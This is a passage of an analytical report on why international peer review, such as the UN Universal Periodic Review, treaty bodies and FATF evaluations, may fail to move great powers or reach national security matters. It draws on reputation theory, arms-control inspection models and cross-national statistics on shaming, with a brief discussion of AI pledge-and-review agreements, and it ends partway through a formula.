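# Limits of peer pressure on great powers and in national security matters

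## What international review is and why power and security might limit it

On 10 November 2026 the United States did not attend a meeting in Geneva where other governments were due to review its human rights record, NPR's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026) reported. The Human Rights Council, the UN body of 47 elected states that runs these reviews, postponed the session to January in the hope that the United States would reconsider, according to AP's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record after Trump* (2026).

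In an international review, governments report on their conduct, hear criticism from other states or from experts, and receive recommendations for change. It is usually called peer review when the reviewers are other states. In *Peer Review*, a study of practice at the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies), Pagani defined it as the systematic assessment of one state's performance by other states, to help that state improve its policies and keep to agreed standards. The reviewed state is free to refuse the advice.

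Reviewers can seldom penalise a government, so any influence a review has must come from something else. *Harder governance built on soft foundations*, a study of three OECD reviews, attributes that influence to peer pressure. It describes an organisation that has no regulatory power and relies on attention from the media, civil society and other member governments. *Peer review and compliance with international anticorruption norms* (2021) adds that governments may learn something during an evaluation. Peer pressure and learning are not obviously limited to small states or harmless subjects, but a government has less to fear from critics whose goodwill it does not need, and critics have little evidence to use if the government keeps the relevant facts secret.

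### Forms of review

In the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), all 193 UN member states are reviewed by other governments. Diplomats from those governments ask questions and make recommendations, and the UN publishes these with the reviewed state's replies. The state does not receive a grade. If it comes out badly, it faces the same questions again about five years later, and in the meantime critics at home and abroad can use the published record against it.

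Treaty bodies review some of the same issues, but their members are independent experts. Each body is a committee attached to one UN human rights treaty, such as the convention against torture, and reviews only states that have joined that treaty. It publishes written findings and recommendations, called concluding observations. If these are critical, the committee can ask for a further report on the most urgent points, and it returns to the matter at the next review, but it has no power to punish. The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an advocacy group, cautions that the UPR is no substitute for expert findings, because governments choose their recommendations partly by their own priorities and by how close they are to the country under review.

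The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, runs the international review that most resembles a graded exam. In a mutual evaluation, specialists from other countries' ministries, regulators and police forces grade a country's laws and, separately, how well those laws work. FATF publishes the report and the grades. It monitors countries with poor grades more closely and, in serious cases, puts them on a public list that banks around the world treat as a warning.

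Thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. It was a political agreement that linked borders and military confidence-building to human rights. The signatories also agreed to hold follow-up meetings, which took place during the Cold War, to discuss how each of them was carrying it out. Their own delegations did the reviewing at conferences that could last for years, and the only formal consequence of a bad result was another conference. Each conference ended in a published document that needed every delegation's consent, so the Soviet Union could keep criticism of itself out of the text, but not out of other delegates' speeches.

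### A Universal Periodic Review from start to end

The Council's working group meets three times a year and reviews up to 14 states at each session, so a full cycle takes about four and a half years (Northeastern University, *Universal Periodic Review*). Lane and Storey (2026), in *Achieving Universality*, divide a cycle into four phases: preparation, the review itself, the state's reply, and implementation. China's fourth review, in January 2024, is easy to follow because ISHR published the review's timetable in advance.

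Preparation produces three documents. The government writes a national report, in principle after consulting people at home. The UN human rights office compiles findings from treaty bodies and other UN experts, and separately summarises submissions from civil society groups. The founding rules, in the UN Human Rights Council's *Institution-building of the United Nations Human Rights Council* (2007), capped the national report at 20 pages and the other two at 10 each, which gave the state as much room as everyone else combined. For China's review, groups had to submit their reports by 18 July 2023, and the three documents were on the UN website by 21 December. The consultation is sometimes only nominal, and taking part can be dangerous. Before China's second review, Cao Shunli organised citizens to demand a say in the process. The authorities detained her in September 2013 as she was about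 to fly to Geneva, and she died in custody the following March.

The review itself is a dialogue of three and a half hours, half an hour longer than the 2007 rules provided. The state under review gets 70 minutes and the others share 140, according to *States under review*, a guide by UPR Info, an organisation that supports the process. Any UN member may speak, whether or not it sits on the Council. Civil society groups may attend but not speak. On 23 January 2024 China's session ran from 9:00 to 12:30, and 163 states had signed up to speak for 45 seconds each. That comes to just over two hours of speeches, each long enough for perhaps two to four recommendations but hardly any argument. Three states chosen by lot, known as the troika, help to run the session and draft its report. China's were Albania, Malawi and the United Arab Emirates.

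According to ISHR, diplomatic allies of the reviewed state commonly use their 45 seconds to offer public support, and some even make recommendations at its request. Recommendations to "continue to" do something are mostly of this friendly kind.

The government then marks each recommendation as "supported", which commits it to act, or "noted", which in effect means refused. Both kinds go into the outcome report, which the full Council adopts some months later after a debate of up to an hour. Civil society groups may comment for the first time at that point. In a policy paper, UPR Info (2026) regrets that governments make so little of the occasion. The state is committing itself in front of its peers and its own public, but many states only repeat what they have already put in writing.

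The state under review is mainly responsible for carrying out the recommendations. The UN encourages states to publish a progress report halfway through the cycle, but China had never done so when its 2024 review began. China's next review, due in 2029, should examine what it did in response to the last one. Under the 2007 rules, the Council may also decide on specific follow-up, and it may "address, as appropriate" a state's persistent refusal to cooperate. The rules set no penalty for a poor record or for failing to attend.

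The UN Human Rights Council made the UPR mild on purpose, founding it as a cooperative and "non-confrontational" process that fully involves the country under review. In practice, the Council does not hold a review unless that country attends. This helped bring nearly every government to Geneva, but it also lets a state delay its review or avoid it altogether by staying away.

### Great powers, security matters and frontier AI

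In this report, a great power is a permanent member of the UN Security Council: Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. This definition is crude because it puts India and Japan in the same class as Comoros. Most of the evidence on great powers also concerns only the United States, China and Russia (or, before 1991, the Soviet Union). But the membership is fixed in advance, so the category cannot be adjusted to fit how states respond to criticism. If "powerful" meant "able to ignore criticism", the claim that powerful states ignore criticism would be true by definition.

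National security matters are those that concern armed forces, weapons, intelligence or counter-terrorism. Everything else, from school segregation to bank supervision, counts as an ordinary subject. Governments largely decide for themselves which subjects are national security matters, and the boundary shifts. AP reported that the Trump administration has defended both its deportations and its killings of alleged drug-runners at sea as ways to keep the country safe. Most reviewers would treat the deportations as an ordinary human rights issue.

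Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model may write software for a bank and analyse intelligence for an army, so frontier AI can be a civilian or a national security matter, depending on which use a reviewer asks about.

In a pledge-and-review agreement, states set their own commitments and are then reviewed on them. The Paris Agreement on climate change is the best-known example. The UPR works partly this way, because a state's voluntary pledges are among the standards reviewers may hold it to.

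AI agreements of this kind would have to rely largely on peer pressure. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), an analysis of international AI texts, notes that neither the G20's AI recommendation nor UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is legally binding, although every UNESCO member government consented to the latter. Inspections could provide stronger assurance that governments are complying. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate and an agreement on advanced chips modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but acknowledges that the world will not adopt such institutions immediately. Until similar institutions exist, a government that breaks an AI pledge mainly risks disapproval from other governments and its own public.

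### Two claims and four combinations

People who doubt international review often argue that major powers will never let outsiders judge them on national security. This argument combines two claims. The power claim is that a strong state can ignore criticism on any subject with few consequences. The security claim is that any government, strong or weak, will resist review of its defences and secrets, because disclosure might help an enemy and because reviewers cannot judge information that is kept from them.

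If power is the main obstacle to international review, better inspection methods will achieve little, because a strong state can ignore an accurate report as easily as a vague one. If the obstacle is secrecy, managed access might work even on a superpower. Managed access means inspection rules that let a state protect its secrets while still showing that it complies.

The two conditions tend to occur together because the great powers also have the largest arsenals and intelligence services. When review fails to change American counter-terrorism policy, either claim could explain the failure, so the case cannot be used to decide between them. Cases where only one condition holds are more useful for testing the claims.

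| | Ordinary subject | Security subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Great power** | UPR records of the United States, China and Russia; the US refusals of 2025 and 2026; UN votes on China's human rights record; Helsinki meetings on Soviet human rights conduct; FATF evaluations of the United States and China | UN expert reviews of US detention and interrogation after 2001; arms inspections involving Washington and Moscow; security exclusions in AI agreements, as they affect the leading AI states |
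| **Other state** | Most countries in the cross-national statistics; UN votes on smaller states; Nicaragua's withdrawal from the Human Rights Council | Arms inspections in smaller states; security exclusions in AI agreements and laws, as they affect everyone else |

Several of these placements are debatable. Soviet leaders regarded dissidents as a threat to the state, and the Final Act was itself partly a security bargain. FATF's standards cover terrorist financing as well as ordinary crime. Even the American refusals are a mixed case. The questions other states had prepared for Washington included some on the death penalty and abortion, according to NPR. Some campaigners also wanted scrutiny of US wars and of the killings at sea. The State Department said it gave the Council "no credibility" and did not cite power or secrecy as its reason.

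A review of frontier AI in the United States or China would involve a great power and, where military or intelligence uses came up, a security subject. The closest precedents therefore involve both obstacles, which makes them the least useful for telling which one limited the review. Reviews of smaller states on security subjects would best test the security claim alone, but the table has the least evidence on them.

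### Four outcomes

A review can succeed in four senses: the state attends, accepts a recommendation, changes a law, or changes its conduct. Much disagreement about whether peer pressure works comes from people using different definitions of success.

Attendance is the easiest thing to count, and the UN has long advertised 100% participation in the UPR. Lane and Storey object that if a state can file no report, or even withdraw, and still be counted as participating, the figure measures something closer to enrolment. Not every lapse is an act of defiance. Cabo Verde submitted no national report for its first review in 2008 because it lacked the capacity to produce one, but its delegation still came to Geneva.

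A government can accept a recommendation without having to do much immediately. In its 2018 review, China accepted recommendations on the rights of LGBTI people, and a crackdown on LGBTI groups followed, according to ISHR. China also labelled many recommendations "accepted and already implemented", which committed it to nothing new. A high acceptance rate may therefore reflect undemanding questions or generous labelling. Acceptance rates can also understate compliance, since a government may publicly decline a recommendation and later carry out part of it.

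A new law is stronger evidence because anyone can compare its text with the recommendation. But it may not be enforced, so FATF grades laws and their effectiveness separately.

Review is ultimately meant to change how states behave. The first objective in the UPR's founding rules is to improve human rights "on the ground". A change in behavior is also the hardest outcome to credit to a review, because governments change course for many reasons, including elections, court rulings and money. If an ally recommended something at the reviewed state's own request, the state's later compliance is not evidence of pressure. On security matters, outsiders may also be unable to observe what a state does, and may only ever see a published change of policy.

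## Theory: why criticism should move some governments and not others

A government under criticism can change its conduct or put up with the consequences. A simple inequality describes the choice. The government changes course when

q × (M + S + D) > C

Here q is the chance that others see the misconduct and criticise it. If they do, the government suffers a material loss M (less aid, trade or finance), a loss of standing S among other states, and political harm D at home. C is the burden of complying, including the loss of whatever the government was gaining from the misconduct. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and their units are arbitrary.

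| Government and subject | q | M | S | D | q × (M + S + D) | C | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid-dependent state, ordinary subject | 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| Great power, ordinary subject | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 5 | No |
| Great power, secret military matter | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.35 | 10 | No |
| Great power with strong domestic critics, ordinary subject | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 8.4 | 5 | Yes |

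On an ordinary subject, the aid-dependent state and the great power without strong domestic critics differ only in M. Better monitoring would not make that great power comply, because even if critics were certain to notice, it would lose 4.5 by refusing and 5 by complying. With monitoring unchanged, it would comply only if its loss of standing rose from 2 to more than 3.75. On the secret military matter, even strong domestic critics would not make a great power comply, because they would seldom find out what had happened. Its expected loss from refusing would be only 0.3 × (0.5 + 2 + 8) = 3.15, while it would lose 10 by complying.

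The power claim is therefore mostly about M, and the security claim is about q and C. The aid-dependent state would also refuse on a secret military matter, because 0.3 × 10 is 3.

The inequality assumes that a government either complies fully or not at all, and that each term can change without affecting the others. Scholars disagree about how large the terms are, and several of their arguments imply that the terms change together.

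### Material loss and reputation

Thompson (2009), discussing a book by the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, lists three reasons for a selfish state to keep its word: reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Reciprocity means that if one state breaks an agreement, others stop complying with it too. This can sustain a tariff agreement, but it has little force in human rights, because no government will free a prisoner for fear that another country will jail its own citizens in response.

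Retaliation belongs under M. Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that states rarely punish misconduct in one area by withholding cooperation in another, and that such punishment is less effective against larger and more powerful states. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over its human rights record, but did not extend the threat to environmental or arms agreements. Most other states made no threat at all.

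It is harder to predict which governments will respond to criticism out of concern for their reputation. Guzman's *Reputation and International Law* (2006) argues that a good reputation is valuable because it makes a state's promises credible, so other states offer more in return for them. Observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply if doing so means giving up no more than some amount X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower amount, Y. A state's reputation changes when it does something observers did not expect.

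Suppose X is 6 and Y is 3, and compare a state with a good reputation to one with a bad reputation. If C, the burden of complying, is 4, refusing damages the good reputation but not the bad one, and complying improves the bad one. If C is 10, observers expect both states to refuse, so refusing damages neither reputation. S therefore tends to shrink as C grows, and the value of 2 for the secret military matter may be too high.

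Guzman accepts that other pressures overwhelm international law more often in national security than in trade. But he disagrees with two legal scholars, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who had largely dismissed reputation as a force in multilateral agreements. He argues that reputation, like any other influence, works at the margin and decides the outcome when the other considerations are nearly balanced. Brewster, responding to Guzman's later book, agrees that reputation matters but thinks he leaves important gaps in explaining how it could sustain much compliance.

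Downs and Jones doubt that a state has a single reputation. They argue that when a state breaks an agreement, others lose trust only in its agreements that face similar pressures and that it values no more than the one it broke. The United States fell behind on its UN dues while paying its NATO bills, and officials at each organization planned around its record there. Likewise, American and European governments quarrelled over bananas while fighting together against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia. On this view, a government that ignores a human rights recommendation need not worry much about its trade deals or alliances.

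Guzman replies that having a separate reputation in each area can strengthen a state's incentive to comply where it cares about future deals. If only its conduct in trade affects its reputation in trade, each trade violation damages that reputation more. By the same logic, the incentive is weaker in areas where the state wants little from future agreements.

Downs and Jones also expect a state's size to matter in trade agreements and alliances, where members can exclude a cheat. Reputation should protect strong states most, because cheating an important partner alarms every state of equal or lesser importance, while cheating a minor one alarms few. Small states also suffer more for their own violations. In human rights agreements, however, a violation affects all members alike, so the damage to a violator's reputation depends on how much it values the agreement. The theory therefore predicts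 weak reputational pressure on almost all states over human rights, not just on great powers.

Downs and Jones's ranking of subjects also fits poorly with the security claim. They expect reputation to improve compliance most in trade and security, and least in human rights and the environment, because security agreements are valuable and trouble in them tends to spread. Guzman instead stresses the temptation to break such agreements. The two positions are compatible if states guard their reputation as allies but still refuse outside review of their armed forces. A government values an alliance far more than a reviewer's optional advice.

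All of this concerns a state's reputation for keeping agreements. S also includes social standing, which is whether other governments regard the state as an honourable member of the international community. Downs and Jones set aside this second meaning of reputation, but concede that the damage to social standing "might of course be as great or greater".

An accused government can also try to limit the damage. Morse and Pratt (2019), who studied accusations of torture against Sweden and Israel, describe a two-stage defence in which the state first denies the allegation or calls the violation an accident, then tries to persuade audiences that it was not serious or will not happen again. Denial is presumably easiest where the government controls the evidence, so secrecy may lower S as well as q.

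### Why security subjects are harder to review

Cooperation is easiest when being cheated does little immediate harm but a breakdown would be damaging in the long run. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, takes this point from Robert Jervis, a theorist of security cooperation, and thinks such conditions are more common in economic affairs. A government can usually retaliate in time against an illegal tariff, but it may lose a war if it discovers a secret weapons programme too late. Lipson also calls the difficulty of monitoring a recurrent obstacle to security cooperation. Opponents of the US–Soviet nuclear weapons treaty SALT II used this difficulty to argue against it.

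Great powers have still sometimes cooperated on security. In the Concert of Europe, after the Napoleonic Wars, they restrained their rivalry, each expecting the others to do the same. The degree of conflict between states may therefore matter more than whether an issue is economic or military.

More inspection could raise a low q, but states often refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why with a formal model in which one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but an inspector who sees a military base may also learn how to attack it. If inspectors learn too much, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

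Let t_min be the least openness that would deter cheating, and t_max the most openness that the inspected state can safely allow. When spying from outside is not enough, a deal is possible only if t_min ≤ t_max. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond compliance, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

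No deal is possible if t_min exceeds t_max. A weapon that is small, quick to make or similar to civilian technology needs closer inspection, which raises t_min. Warships should therefore be easier to limit than cyber weapons. Other secrets at the same site lower t_max, particularly in a closed society where the army runs the site. Civilian firms in a country with a free press can admit inspectors at less risk.

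Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in cases with very different weapons and governments. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The resulting doubts contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weakness, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

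Inspection can therefore raise both q and C in the inequality. Suppose a great power has strong domestic critics and a secret military programme. Making discovery certain would raise its expected loss to 10.5, just above C, which is 10. But if the inspections also exposed other secrets worth 1 to a rival, C would rise to 11 and the government would still refuse. Managed access is meant to raise q with a smaller increase in C.

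The obstacle varies over time. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval in a rival country can open the way to inspection. A government that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure, and may then think a closely monitored deal is worth the risk. In an arms agreement, unlike in peer review, the other side also gives up weapons in return. That gain offsets part of C, so success in arms control does not show that criticism alone would have worked.

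### Why great powers might still respond

One argument against the power claim is that S may be large for great powers, because they want to lead and leadership depends partly on whether other governments will follow. The political scientist Rochelle Terman told UChicago News that states rely on one another for status, esteem and recognition as well as for security and trade. If the great power in the ordinary-subject example stood to lose 5 in standing instead of 2, its expected loss would be 6 and it would comply. In Guzman's model, the most ambitious states also have a reason to be careful, because a reputation is worth more to a government that expects to negotiate many future agreements.

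Beijing's answer to American criticism of its treatment of minorities in Xinjiang is some evidence that status matters. According to Aloisi's (2024) review of Terman's book on shaming, China replied with propaganda about American treatment of minorities and American imperialism. A government indifferent to its standing would have had little reason to respond. But defending a reputation is often easier than changing the conduct that damaged it, so the reply does not show that S was greater than C.

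*Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2009) makes a different argument, which focuses more on the people who stand to gain from rights than on pressure from the UN or other governments. A ratified treaty can put a neglected issue on a government's agenda, give lawyers a text to cite in court, and make campaigners more confident that organising will succeed. Using statistics and case studies, Simmons finds that ratification improves rights on average. If peer review works in the same way, a great power could ignore foreign diplomats in Geneva and still have to answer to its own judges and voters.

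This is hard to apply to great powers for two reasons. First, Simmons finds the largest gains in countries that are neither stable autocracies nor stable democracies, and none of the five great powers clearly belongs to that group today. Campaigners in a stable autocracy may have no safe way to organise, and a stable democracy may already protect most of the rights in question. Second, Conrad and Ritter (2014) argue that treaties encourage popular mobilisation, which threatens leaders and gives them more reason to repress, while effective courts give them less reason to. Domestic pressure should therefore be most reliable where campaigners can sue.

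Terman, in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), adds that the same criticism can have different effects depending on who makes it. Criticism from a friend is credible because the friend puts a valuable relationship at risk. A rival risks little and often has something to gain, so the target can dismiss the accusation as hostile propaganda. Saudi Arabia released some political prisoners after American criticism over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. According to Aloisi, Terman attributes the releases to that pressure.

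Criticism from a rival may even help its target, since voters can reward a leader for defying foreigners. D in the inequality then becomes negative. If D fell from 2 to −2, the great power's expected loss on an ordinary subject would drop from 3.6 to 0.4. The aid-dependent state's expected loss would drop from 8 to 4.8, and that state would refuse too. Uganda shows that this is possible. When the United States threatened economic sanctions over an anti-homosexuality bill in 2014, President Museveni signed the bill, and a prominent Ugandan journalist said he did so because of the public threat. Keen (2025), another reviewer, takes this example from the book.

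Keen also describes survey experiments by Terman in which Americans exposed to criticism of the United States became less willing to mobilise for human rights, although Americans largely approved of such criticism of other countries. This casts doubt on the hope that review will help critics at home. But courts and organised campaigners do not need majority support to use a recommendation, so the experiments leave much of Simmons's mechanism intact.

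The relational theory implies that criticism from a great power's allies should count, but those allies have a great deal to lose by speaking. Aloisi notes that Muslim countries, especially in Africa, have kept silent about the persecution of Uighurs because of China's investments and influence. Power can therefore lower q even when everyone knows the facts. Keen warns against treating silence as the safe choice, since reluctance to criticise Sudan's government proved deeply damaging during the famine of the late 1980s, which later public exposure helped to end.

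### What each view predicts

The competing views would lead an observer to expect different things.

| View | Expected if it is right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Power is the obstacle | Great powers refuse costly recommendations on ordinary subjects that smaller states accept | A great power gives way with no material loss in prospect |
| Security is the obstacle | Small states resist review of their defences too, and great powers give more ground on ordinary subjects | Great powers resist equally on all subjects, or small states open their defences readily |
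| Great powers value status | They work hard to avoid public criticism and make real concessions, above all when seeking to lead | They answer criticism with propaganda or absence and change nothing |
| Domestic critics matter most | Policy changes after courts, legislators or campaigners take up a recommendation | Policy changes without domestic pressure, or never changes despite it |
| Relations between states matter most | Friends' recommendations succeed more often, and rivals' criticism provokes defiance | The critic's identity makes no difference to the response |

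Some of these observations are ambiguous. A great power may accept more advice from friendly governments because they ask for less, so a fair test has to compare recommendations of similar difficulty. A government that lobbies hard against a critical vote may be protecting its standing abroad or its image at home.

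## Cross-national statistics: whom criticism costs and whom it spares

Researchers can estimate one term of the inequality, the material loss M, from public aid figures. In *The Cost of Shame*, Lebovic and Voeten (2009) tested whether aid recipients received less aid after the UN Commission on Human Rights condemned them in a resolution. The Commission, which the Human Rights Council replaced in 2006, consisted of government representatives.

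A condemning resolution was associated with a sizeable reduction in aid from multilateral organisations, especially the World Bank. The condemned country's total bilateral aid, which comes directly from other governments, did not fall. This pattern held across different statistical models.

### How a symbolic resolution came to cost money

Lebovic and Voeten argue that the Commission gave lenders political cover. A government that cuts its own aid to punish torture abroad bears all the losses, perhaps of influence or contracts, so it has little incentive to act even if it disapproves. A multilateral lender spreads those losses across its members, but the World Bank's rules restrict it from judging a borrower's politics. A Commission resolution gave the Bank information about the abuses and let it act on a judgement that other governments had already made in public.

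Human rights abuse, measured independently, had no separate effect on multilateral aid, which also supports this account. On average, a government that tortured prisoners but escaped condemnation did not lose loans as a result.

Terman and Voeten (2017) note in *The relational politics of shame* that a condemnatory resolution also showed that a government had failed to gather enough friends to shield it. If lenders reacted partly to that isolation, some of the lost aid was a penalty for weakness rather than abuse. The two explanations would be hard to separate statistically, because a country can lose its friends and its loans in the same year.

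The study measures whether governments lost multilateral aid, not whether they changed their conduct. A government that lost much of its aid and kept torturing people would still count towards the result. In terms of the inequality, condemnation raised M for these countries, but the study does not estimate whether M ever outweighed C, the burden of complying.

### The great powers missing from the data

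A sample of aid recipients excludes Britain, France and the United States because they give aid rather than receive it. China, as a developing country, could have provided evidence about a great power, but the Commission never condemned it. The data therefore contain no year in which China could have lost aid because of a condemning resolution.

The finding that shaming hurts dependent states does not show that it fails on strong ones. A state that receives no aid cannot lose any, but a great power might lose investment, export orders, standing or support at home after criticism, and aid figures would not show these losses. Kahn-Nisser (2018), in *When the targets are members and donors*, cites research that links shaming to foreign investment and trade as well as to aid. Great powers have a great deal of investment and trade, so their M may be small relative to their economies without being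 zero.

A better test would include an interaction, which lets the effect of criticism vary with another feature of the case, such as how much the target depends on the critic. Esarey and DeMeritt (2017) apply this idea to aid in *Political Context and the Consequences of Naming and Shaming for Human Rights*. They argue that a donor will ignore a condemnation, or even work against it, if the donor gets a military advantage from the recipient or pleases voters at home by supporting it. Donors with little political interest in the recipient are freer to punish it.

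This may explain why Lebovic and Voeten found no change in bilateral aid. If some donors cut aid to a condemned government while others raised it to protect a partner, the total could stay the same even though condemnation affected many individual decisions.

In a 2017 article, the political scientists Simone Dietrich and Amanda Murdie examined how donors deliver aid after international campaign groups criticise a recipient. A donor can keep spending in the country but send the money through charities and other private bodies instead of the government. They found an effect of shaming on minor donors but not on major ones, whose decisions would hurt a government most.

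These studies vary the donor's interests or importance, but not the target's own power. Under Esarey and DeMeritt's argument, a small state with a useful military base might escape punishment even though it could not defy its critics alone. Great powers probably enjoy similar protection, since few governments can risk bad relations with the United States or China, but this is an inference from evidence about their client states.

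### Does conduct change?

In 2008 the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton published the first global statistical analysis of whether governments behave better after international publicity. It covered 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and counted criticism from campaign groups, the news media and the UN. The abuses it tracked included murder, torture, forced disappearance, and violations of electoral and other political rights.

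Governments often strengthened political rights after criticism, for example by holding elections, but state violence usually continued and sometimes increased. Hafner-Burton suggested that some leaders cannot control the police and soldiers who commit abuses, while others use violence to offset the political risks of their reforms.

Governments conceded more on electoral and legal rules than on the use of force. This finding bears only indirectly on the claim about national security, because the study covered domestic repression rather than military secrets.

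Such effects are also hard to estimate because critics usually target governments that are already behaving badly, and some of those governments are about to behave worse. Abuses that follow criticism may therefore have other causes. Estimation is even harder if critics also go easy on certain governments for political reasons.

### Who escapes criticism

In a 2006 article, Lebovic and Voeten studied how the Commission chose its targets. Later researchers cite the article for opposite purposes. Kahn-Nisser describes the Commission's criticism as driven mainly by norms, while Terman and Voeten cite the article as evidence that factors other than actual abuses influence shaming. The 2006 results are consistent with both descriptions. After the Cold War, the Commission's choices depended less on alliances and power than before, and more on how governments treated their people.

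Independent experts might be expected to care less about politics than diplomats do. Kahn-Nisser tested this on the Committee against Torture, the expert body that monitors the UN convention against torture. The committee's concluding observations list positive points and points of concern separately. Kahn-Nisser used a computer program to count both in the observations published from 2002 to 2017, and checked its counts against 114 documents coded by hand. Her main measure was the ratio of positive points to points of concern.

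States that voted more often with the United States in the UN General Assembly received more favourable reports. Voting with China or Russia made no detectable difference. In 2014, for example, the committee criticised Japan extensively and Ukraine very little, although Ukraine's government was far more repressive. Japan was twice as likely as Ukraine to vote against the United States. Kahn-Nisser suggests that people working within the UN avoid upsetting its largest donor, which has repeatedly linked its funding to the treatment of its allies.

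The association appears in all six of her models, but in four of them it is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if there were no real association, chance alone would produce one this strong up to one time in ten. A non-aggression pact with the United States, her other measure of friendship, has a clear association only in the simplest model, which has no control variables. She also enters zeros for years in which the committee published no report on a country, so her larger models may not separate how harshly the committee judged a country from whether it reviewed that country at all.

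Oddly, more repressive countries also received more positive reports in several models. Kahn-Nisser interprets this as a sign that the committee's reports do not track other experts' assessments. Repressive governments may also be better at keeping information from the committee, which would lower q, but the models do not test that explanation. Kahn-Nisser warns against reading any of the results as causal.

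Kahn-Nisser left the United States, China and Russia out of the models because a state always votes with itself, which would distort the comparison. Her results therefore concern how the committee treats America's friends and do not show whether it spares America.

Selective criticism is sometimes less systematic. *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights* (Kinzelbach and Lehmann, 2015) examined a small sample of criticism by the European Union and its member states. Although these governments regularly coordinate on human rights, their choice of targets appeared erratic, apart from occasional joint statements on prominent individual cases.

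### Criticism between friends in the UPR

Terman and Voeten studied 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions of the UPR and graded each one by how much it demanded. Governments accepted 96% of the mildest recommendations, which praised the reviewed state or asked for very little, 84% of those that asked for general action, and 56% of those that demanded a specific change.

When two governments voted alike in the General Assembly, one was more likely to speak at the other's review but made milder recommendations. Average severity was 0.13 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 3, when a pair's voting was one standard deviation closer, which is a typical difference between two pairs of states. States also made slightly milder recommendations to formal allies and to the countries that sold them weapons.

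Tunisia's 2008 review shows how the small differences can add up. Of the 64 states that spoke, more than 50 used their time to congratulate the government. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy. France, the former colonial power and also a donor, avoided the subjects of torture and freedom of expression.

Friends sometimes criticised each other severely. Military allies made 1,454 recommendations of the highest severity, and arms suppliers made 339 to their customers. Terman and Voeten compared how governments answered recommendations of similar severity on the same subject from different reviewers. This partly provides the fair test that the relational theory needs. The table gives the estimated change in the chance of acceptance, in percentage points, with other factors held constant.

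| Feature of the recommendation | All recommendations | Most demanding only |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer votes more like the reviewed state, by one standard deviation | +6 | +8 |
| Reviewer supplies it with arms | +5 | +6 |
| Reviewer is a formal military ally | +1 (not significant) | +2 (not significant) |
| Reviewer provides all of its aid, compared with none | +9 | +5 (not significant) |
| Subject is women, children or trafficking | +10 | +16 |
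| Subject is torture, the death penalty or similar | −4 | −5 |
| Subject is migration | −6 | −12 |

The aid result matters most for the claim that governments accept criticism mainly because critics can hurt them. If that claim is right, states that depend on a donor should accept that donor's criticism. They did so in the full model of all recommendations, but the effect was not significant when the researchers tested aid without the other relationships or looked only at the most demanding recommendations. The evidence on arms supplies is more consistent and suggests that dependence matters.

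Agreement in UN votes had an equally consistent effect. Because it measures shared views more than leverage, this gives some support to the idea that governments listen to critics they regard as friendly. But the scale has only three levels, so two recommendations for specific changes can get the same rating even if one is much harder to carry out, and friendly governments may choose the easier kind.

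None of the subject categories corresponds to national security. Governments were only 4 or 5 points less likely to accept recommendations in the nearest one, which covers torture and executions. They were 28 points less likely to accept a demand for specific change than the mildest kind of recommendation. Governments in the UPR seem to care more about how much a reviewer asks of them than about which human right is involved. That comparison cannot be extended to weapons or intelligence, which reviewers raise much less often.

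Acceptance alone is also weak evidence of how a state will act. Terman and Voeten cite a count by UPR Info in which states had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they accepted and 19% of the others by halfway to the next review. Some of the difference must arise because governments accept recommendations they already intend to carry out.

In a later study of the UPR, from 2022, Terman and the political scientist Joshua Byun found that states tended to press their adversaries on the most sensitive subjects, such as political repression and physical abuse, and to raise safer ones with their friends. This makes peer review less useful for the gravest abuses, because a government hears about them mainly from rivals, whose advice it is less likely to accept than that of friends.

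The problem could be worse for a great power, because it has more to offer its friends in return for silence. Terman and Voeten's main model cannot test this, because it uses fixed effects to give each reviewed state its own baseline, so that a generally cooperative country does not distort the comparison between critics. That baseline absorbs any general tendency of the United States or China to refuse recommendations. The model can test whether a typical state responds differently to friends and rivals, but not whether great powers respond less than other states.

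### Too few great powers to compare

A researcher could remove the fixed effects and add a variable for great-power status. The estimate would then rest on five countries, all of which have a Security Council veto, nuclear weapons and large arms industries. If they refused more recommendations than other states, a regression could not show which of these advantages was responsible.

Narrowing the group to the United States, China and Russia leaves even fewer cases for testing an explanation. Suppose a researcher has one average acceptance rate for each country and tries to explain the differences by how democratic each is and how much it depends on trade. A model with a starting level and these two variables has three numbers to adjust, so it will almost always fit the three cases perfectly, even if neither variable has anything to do with acceptance.

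Collecting more years of data helps less than it seems to, because a state's conduct in one year resembles its conduct in the next. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent observations is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

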